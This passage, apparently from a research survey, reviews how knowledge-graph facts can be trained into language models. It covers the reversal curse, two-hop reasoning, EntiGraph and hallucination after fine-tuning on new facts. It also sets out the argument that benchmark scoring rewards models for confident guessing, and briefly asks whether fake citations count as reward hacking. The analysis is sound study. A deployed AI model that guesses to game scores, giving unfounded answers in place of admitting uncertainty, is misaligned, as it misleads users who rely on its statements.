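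Several changes to training can help models answer reversed questions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on each text forwards and backwards but keep names intact, so it also sees text like "Florence in born was Dante Alighieri". They report far better results on reversed questions with the same amount of computation. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data for a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success rate on these questions from near zero to 50%. SKILL already included a remedy, because it hid the subject of a triple in some examples and the object in others. PretrainRL trains only from question to answer, so its gains may not carry over to reversed questions.

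The problem seems smaller in current models but has not gone away. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer questions in both directions about most of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but the models in that study still did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. This gap disappeared with multiple-choice questions, so the models had evidently stored enough to recognise answers they could not always produce. Writing out intermediate reasoning helped most with reversed questions and obscure facts.

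### Joining two facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine facts learned separately. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a fictional city). They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the chains, the training also included two-hop questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach the models to combine facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 chains.

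All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also answered the two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order of a model's layers is a possible cause, but it does not seem to fully explain the failure. Text passes through the layers once, so the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one that stores her birthplace. If this were the only cause and facts were spread randomly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Accuracy also did not improve when Balesni and colleagues forced the first fact into the early layers and the second into later ones.

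The models could combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

Varying the wording of facts in training is not enough for a model to combine them in new questions. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models trained on synthetic biographies in five wordings answered one-hop questions almost perfectly but two- and three-hop questions at chance level. The researchers tried nine ways of enriching the training text, but two-hop accuracy stayed at chance for people absent from the enriched examples, regardless of model size. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*,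 Zhang and Chen (2026) similarly found that standard models answered almost no two-hop questions correctly if the linking entity was absent from all the two-hop training examples.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research showing that a model often finds the linking entity but its later layers fail to use it. For facts added by fine-tuning, Shi (2026) suggests in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that this happens because the new fact is stored near the model's output, where it affects the next word, while the second lookup reads from the middle layers, which still contain the old fact. For example, a model that has learned a person's new citizenship can state it, but names the old country's leader when asked who leads the person's country. Shi's method stores the fact where the second lookup can read it. Models then combined the new facts more often than facts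 they already knew, so training facts into the weights does not inherently cause the failure.

Recent large models are also better at combining facts from their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%. When meaningless filler after the question gave Gemini more computation, it answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. There is a small chance that Gemini reasoned before answering without showing it, because its developer does not let users switch reasoning off. The facts were also famous and appear in many contexts in training text, so the result may not apply to a new triple about an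 obscure company.

The failure matters less to most users than it did in 2023, because current models can write out their steps before answering. It still matters when a model has to use a fact in passing, such as mid-paragraph. It probably also explains much of SKILL's failure on two-hop questions, which its T5 models had to answer without writing out steps.

### EntiGraph

If a model cannot join facts that it learned separately, developers can join them in the training text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, do this with a method called EntiGraph. Their aim was to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The texts contain only 1.3 million tokens, too few for ordinary continued pretraining. EntiGraph expands them in two steps:

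1. A language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, reads a document and lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in it.
2. For each pair and each group of three entities, it receives the document again and writes a text about how they are related.

The second step produces variety because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each gives the writer a different topic. The generated text came to 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much as the original.

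The team trained Llama 3 8B on this text twice, mixed with ordinary web text, and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the documents. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. GPT-4, also without the documents, scored 51.3%. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Training on plain paraphrases helped, but adding more of them raised accuracy less than adding more EntiGraph text did. The team stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens, so it did not test the effect of a much larger number of paraphrases.

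Llama without EntiGraph training scored 60.4% when given retrieved passages, so EntiGraph alone provided about 80% of the gain from retrieval. Combining the two raised the score to 62.6%. The retrieval system found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, and GPT-4 scored 86.1% when given the full document, so the main limit was evidently the small Llama model's reading ability. A stronger model might gain much more from retrieval than from EntiGraph.

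Yang and colleagues argue that EntiGraph adds no new knowledge but rearranges what the documents contain. If one passage relates A to B and another relates B to C, the generated text can state how A relates to C, and the model can then memorise that relation directly. They describe the share of all entity pairs whose relation the model knows after t generated texts as

K(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μₖ · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

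Here p is the share that the documents state outright and C is the further share that follows from chains of stated relations. The pairs in C are divided into groups, where μₖ is the share in group k and aₖ is the chance that one more text covers a given pair in that group. With invented values of p = 0.1, C = 0.5 and a single group with a = 0.01, the model has learned 42% of the relations after 100 texts and almost 60% after 500. The share learned can never exceed 60%, because the remaining relations do not follow from the documents. The curve fits the measured accuracy well, although a formula with so many adjustable values could fit many curves.

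### Later methods and a simpler rival

EntiGraph works within one document at a time. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) links entities across documents, which should help with questions that draw on several sources. On such questions, its accuracy kept rising with more generated text, while EntiGraph's levelled off once that text exceeded 1.5 times the original. On QuALITY, where the stories have little in common, it did slightly worse than EntiGraph.

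In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model devises its own ways of studying each document, without a knowledge graph. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly answered 66% of a set of SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia, about four times as many as after plain fine-tuning.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, question whether any of this complexity is necessary. Their method rewrites each document using the same seven prompts, for outputs such as key concepts, implications, a case study or a teacher's explanation. The table shows closed-book accuracy in percent, with equal amounts of generated text for each test. The SQuAD questions concern short Wikipedia passages, and the MultiHop-RAG questions draw on several news articles.

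| Training text | SQuAD (Qwen2.5-7B) | QuALITY (Llama 3 8B) | MultiHop-RAG (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 39.3 | 73.2 |
| Paraphrases | 86.9 | – | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.6 | 52.3 | – |
| Active Reading | 90.3 | 51.8 | 84.4 |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2 | 84.3 |
| SPA | 91.3 | 57.0 | 88.4 |

On QuALITY, SPA's lead over EntiGraph is small enough to be chance, but SPA used a writing model that costs about a fiftieth as much. SPA's lead is larger on MultiHop-RAG, though the untrained model already scores 73.2% there, which suggests that many of the questions are easy to guess. At the least, useful variety does not require a graph of entities.

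The SQuAD results also make plain paraphrasing look more effective. With 120 million tokens of paraphrases, about 4,000 times the length of the original text, the model came within five points of the 91.4% it scored when given the passages. SQuAD asks for single facts, much like those in a knowledge graph, while QuALITY asks about whole stories. Enough paraphrasing may therefore work for simple facts, and more elaborate rewriting may help mainly when questions require connecting information. Corrupting random tokens in the training text, as in *KItCAT*, improves results further with either paraphrases or EntiGraph text.

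### Turning a graph into training text

These methods all start from documents, which contain far more detail than triples, so their results apply only indirectly to a graph like Wikidata, but they still suggest how to write the training text. Polishing the sentences probably isn't worth much effort. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) compared adapters trained on the same parts of a graph, written either as fixed templates or as natural prose, and found no detectable difference in closed-book accuracy. The test covered only 120 entities, but SKILL's comparison of triples with KELM sentences had a similar outcome.

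The direction in which a fact is written matters more, and a developer can write each triple both ways, as "Dante was born in Florence" and "Florence is the birthplace of Dante". A program can do this easily because each triple identifies its subject and object. Writing both is most useful for relations with one or a few answers in each direction, such as a company and its chief executive. Thousands of people were born in Florence, so training on the reversed sentence cannot teach a model to give one right answer to "Who was born in Florence?"

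For questions that join facts, the training text should follow paths through the graph and state both the steps and the conclusion, for example that Dante was born in Florence and the Arno runs through Florence, so the Arno runs through Dante's birthplace. A graph makes such paths easy to find, but there are too many to write them all. If each entity has ten relations, there are about 100 two-step paths and 1,000 three-step paths from every entity. Developers would have to choose the paths that users are likely to ask about, or train the model to write out its own steps. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) uses the second method, rewarding a model for reasoning that matches a path of one to three steps in the graph. On unseen questions, this improved accuracy compared with fine-tuning alone by 7.5% when the question needed four steps and 11.1% when it needed five.

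Cost and accuracy also limit how much text a graph can supply. At 13 tokens per triple, the 45 million triples behind KELM contain about 585 million tokens, and expanding them as much as EntiGraph expanded its documents would produce about 200 billion. The same rate of expansion would cost less for a company with a small private graph. But a triple contains much less information than a book, so a model writing long texts from single triples would be more likely to invent details like KELM's Albanian actor. KELM's precautions of grouping triples and filtering out unfaithful sentences would therefore matter even more.

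## Whether better recall makes general output more reliable

Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly, and declines the other 40. A second model answers all 100 and gets 50 right. The second has better recall and would rank higher on most leaderboards, but half of its answers are wrong, compared with a third of the first model's. A user who can't check the answers is usually better off with the first model.

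Two OpenAI models had nearly the same recall on SimpleQA but very different error rates. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. When the models answered, o4-mini was right about 24% of the time and GPT-5-thinking-mini about 46%. A model that recalls more facts after training on a knowledge graph therefore may not make fewer false statements. That depends on how the training changes its other answers and how readily it guesses.

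### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether learning new facts makes a model less accurate about old ones. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and the Wikidata questions in EntityQuestions. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt, one at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the facts. A fact was "highly known" if the model always got it right at temperature 0, "maybe known" if it sometimes did, and "weakly known" if it got it right only at the higher temperature.

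They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers that contained different shares of unknown facts. The test questions concerned other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on separate validation questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the examples.

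The table shows percentage accuracy for models fine-tuned on a single kind of fact, and on the natural mixture.

| Facts used in fine-tuning | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, at the peak | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
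| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on facts it did not know, the model missed 44% of the questions it had always answered correctly at temperature 0 before fine-tuning. These models answered every question, so a false answer replaced each correct answer they lost.

Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

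accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact thus lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven relations that were absent from the fine-tuning data, so learning where obscure places are, for example, can apparently make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Both effects were smaller on these relations, at +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones.

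Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. Both work, but neither is much use to someone who wants the model to learn those facts, because a model stopped early has not yet learned most of them.

They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown questions. At the peak, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with training on the real answers, this reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36% of all questions, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%.

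The experiment covered only one model and short answers, and it trained on question-answer pairs, whereas many attempts to inject a graph train on sentences or triples mixed with ordinary text. SKILL trained on such a mix and slightly raised T5's scores on TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions compared with the original models, so adding facts does not necessarily damage what a model already knows. Still, Gekhman and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers took the risk into account and matched their instruction-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

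### Which new facts do the most damage

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeated the test with invented people, which let them control exactly what the model knew. Each person had a birth year, death year, university and major. The team taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of one group of these people through continued pretraining and held back the details of the others. They then fine-tuned it on questions and tested it on people from the first group who did not appear in the fine-tuning.

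Accuracy on an attribute, such as majors, fell by more than half when every fine-tuning question about it concerned unknown people. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real facts from EntityQuestions. The team ran its key experiments on three more models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and these runs are good confirmation of the earlier result.

Dang and colleagues also found that the share of new facts matters less than whether a whole type of fact is new. When the training set included some familiar people's majors alongside unfamiliar ones, accuracy declined slowly until the unfamiliar ones dominated. But when all the majors were unfamiliar, even a small number of them severely reduced accuracy. A company's private graph may well be the worst case, because every fact under a relation such as "internal product code" is new to the model.

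They explain the errors by a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each input word affects the next word. After training on unknown facts, the person's name influenced the answer less, and the surrounding words influenced it more. Adding a few known facts late in training restored the name's influence and greatly reduced the errors. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues' remedies, this one leaves the new facts in the training data.

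Developers may also be able to avoid much of the damage by training the model on a graph's facts as text before training it on questions about them. In the experiment, the "known" people were also new to the model at first, but it learned about them through continued pretraining before it saw any questions. Fine-tuning on questions about them was then harmless enough to serve as the baseline.

### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

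Kalai and colleagues believe that ordinary evaluation encourages unfounded answers on a much larger scale. In a 2025 paper, they examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains some false statements. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so guessing persists even though several training techniques are known to reduce hallucination.

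*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the argument, opens with the question of what "PGGB" stands for. In November 2025, ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek proposed "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. A single triple could have supplied that answer, but the models could also have avoided the error by saying they did not know.

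Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) · L

This is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. It should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is 1, more than 75% when it is 3, and more than 90% when it is 9. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty of 1 gives the cautious model 20 points and the other model none.

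The 2026 paper tests how scoring affects the choice of a simple precaution, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives percentages of the 4,326 questions. The percentages for wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
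|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, the check improved every model's score.

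The experiment shows convincingly that accuracy can favour the less reliable of two systems. It does not show that a model trained under different scoring would hallucinate less, because it involved no training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly points out that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but does not test their effects separately.

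### What the argument implies for adding facts

Let k be the share of questions whose answers a model knows, g the share of the others on which it guesses, and c the chance that a guess is right. Then

right = k + (1 − k) · g · c

wrong = (1 − k) · g · (1 − c)

Teaching a model more facts reduces its wrong answers as long as it still guesses at the same share of the questions it doesn't know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows the answers to 40% of questions, guesses at half of the rest, and gets 10% of its guesses right. It then answers 43% of all questions correctly and 27% incorrectly. If new facts raise the share it knows to 50%, it answers 52.5% correctly and 22.5% incorrectly. But if the same training also teaches it to guess whenever it doesn't know, it answers 55% correctly and 45% incorrectly, which is the highest recall of the three cases but the lowest precision.

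A method that trains only on questions with answers, such as PretrainRL, could easily raise g, and PretrainRL's accuracy on PopQA cannot rule this out. Developers who inject facts should report wrong answers and abstentions separately, and they could include some questions where the right response is to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on hallucination gives a reason to expect some benefit from training on a graph. The bound rises with the number of facts that appear only once in the training text, and repeating a triple means its fact no longer appears only once. This helps only with facts in the graph, though, and users will ask about others.

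Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can look facts up, scoring without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever a search fails. A model can then learn to continue from its own knowledge after a failed lookup, as KARLA did.

### Replies to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole diagnosis. They argue that a language model has no internal representation of what it does not know and, because it must always produce a next word, writes something plausible where its training text is sparse. On this view, "I don't know" is only another learned pattern of words, and changing the rewards cannot teach the model when to use it.

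Their evidence comes from the Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks a model's answer against a knowledge graph or similar store and blocks it if the check fails. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, it let no false answers through. This is useful for narrow fields with a complete and accurate graph. But it is weak evidence about why models hallucinate, because such a checker would block false answers whatever their cause.

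The evidence suggests that a model can learn when to abstain. After "I don't know" training, Gekhman and colleagues' model was right far more often on the questions it answered. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites findings that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. If a model abstains mostly on questions it would have got wrong, it makes no difference to a user whether this is called self-knowledge or a pattern of words.

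The same paper also summarises a mathematical objection, that no computable language model can be right about every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system can avoid false statements without being right about everything. For example, a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator and a default reply of "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Such a system would be very limited as a language model, but it shows that a model can avoid hallucinating if it abstains often enough.

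In practice, benchmarks are only one source of the incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference from their ratings. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not remove it.

The 2026 experiment suggests that stating the penalty is not enough. When the question said that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a right answer would gain, GPT-5's average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, Kalai and colleagues found that all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had refused every question. Current models evidently respond to incentives but poorly estimate how likely they are to be right. Training with such penalties might correct this.

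### From short questions to long answers

A model can either answer a short question or abstain. In a long answer, it can also leave out doubtful details, but it has many more chances to be wrong. If each statement is right with probability p and errors are independent, an answer with n statements has no errors with probability pⁿ. At 95% per statement, only about 21% of biographies with 30 statements would have no errors.

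*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on answers of about 200 words. Its program picks a random entity from Wikidata and asks for an overview that includes three particular facts, such as the occupation, birthplace and children of the actor Robin Williams. A first check detects abstentions and compares the answer with a description of the entity to see whether the model is writing about the right subject. A second check looks for the three facts. Each fact earns one point, and so does declining the whole question.

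The table shows some of the results in percent. The accuracy figure includes the credit for abstentions and an adjustment for difficulty. "Wrong subject" is a share of the answers given, and "wrong or missing facts" is a share of the facts requested, counting only answers about the right subject.

| Model | Adjusted accuracy | Declined | Wrong subject | Wrong or missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
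| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.6 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.6 | 49.7 | 7.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.1 | 0.4 | 21.6 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 31.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 2.5 | 60.2 | 51.7 |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 mini declined half of the questions and made fewer errors on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote about the right subject in 38.8% of cases. Llama declined more often, so it wrote about the wrong subject in 30.0% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. As with short questions, a model's error rate therefore depends partly on how often it declines to answer.

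Better recall carries over less well to the details. GPT-5 mini declined to answer half the questions and still got 28% of the requested facts wrong in the answers it gave, about the same as GPT-4.1, which declined almost none. Among the stronger models, about 40% of the answers had one wrong fact and 19% had two or three. These answers probably mislead users the most, because fluent, mostly accurate text gives little sign of which detail is false.

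The benchmark somewhat overstates this problem because it counts an omitted fact as a hallucination. A model loses as much for leaving out a birthplace it is unsure of as for inventing one, so the scoring rewards guessing within an answer, even though it gives credit for declining the whole question. The automatic fact check also did not match human judgments in about 12% of cases, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

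Neither SKILL nor PretrainRL tested long answers. The best evidence that a store of facts helps with long answers comes from the FActScore gains of the Large Memory Language Models, but these models looked the facts up. KILM reduced hallucinations in conversation without lookups, but it learned from short descriptions rather than triples. When facts from a graph are trained into a model's weights, a gain on short questions is currently weak evidence that the model's long answers are more accurate.

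### Scores of leading models in late 2026

The best current models have improved in both recall and precision. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. It scores each model by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 4 Carbon leads the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

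We can estimate the shares of right and wrong answers from the published figures. The GPT-5.5 row comes from an earlier set of Artificial Analysis results, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two rows.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 93% |
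| GPT-5.5 (earlier results) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 61% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the best recall of any model on the list, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate model in its time, but it ranked only third on net score. So even among frontier models, the most accurate model is not the most reliable one, though a user who can easily check answers might still prefer it.

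Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 9 points in recall but also gives 17 points more wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 per error, Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher when errors carry no penalty, as in a brainstorm or a quiz, so the better model depends on the use.

These tests measure recall, but many products can also search the web. Google's FACTS benchmark tests models with and without search, using separate sets of questions. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, reports the accuracy figures in the table, which are for models from late 2025. The last column shows results on a test of how well a model keeps to a source document.

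| Model | From memory | With search | Keeping to a given source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

The best and worst of the three models differ by 46 points when answering from memory and by 11 points with search. The questions differ between the two settings, so the comparison doesn't precisely measure what search adds, but it suggests that recall matters much less once a model can look things up. The scores also don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions on SimpleQA, and some of its low score from memory here may also reflect caution.

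Even with search, the models failed on 16% to 27% of the questions. Better recall could prevent some of these failures, for example by helping a model notice that a web page is wrong, but others have causes that learning more facts would not fix.

### Errors that triples cannot cure

A fact that has changed since training is a particular problem for a model that has learned to abstain only when unsure. Repeating a triple during training makes its object more probable, so the model will be confident in the old answer. Lowering the temperature improved precision in Hron and colleagues' experiment, but neither that nor an error penalty will prevent this kind of mistake.

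Disputed claims are hard to express as triples. A graph can name several inventors of the light bulb, but the list does not show what each contributed or how strong each claim is. The theory of hallucination has a similar gap. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which the later papers build, has no separate notion of truth. A "fact" is whatever the source documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate only by stating something absent from Wikipedia. Under this definition, a widely repeated error in the source would count as correct. Robertson and colleagues add that Wikidata covers non-English subjects and marginalised topics poorly, so the graph may leave out one side's evidence.

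A model can also misuse correct information that it has been given. In the FACTS test that supplies a source document, the three models scored only 62% to 70%, and adding facts to their weights would not address failures to follow the document. Added facts also would not help when a model misunderstands the question. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a model can give an accurate answer about mobile phones.

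Models can still make reasoning errors when no outside fact is missing. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts, and the public chatbots Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. A graph could store the letter counts for this word, but not for every string a user might ask about. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, answered reliably by spelling the word and checking each letter.
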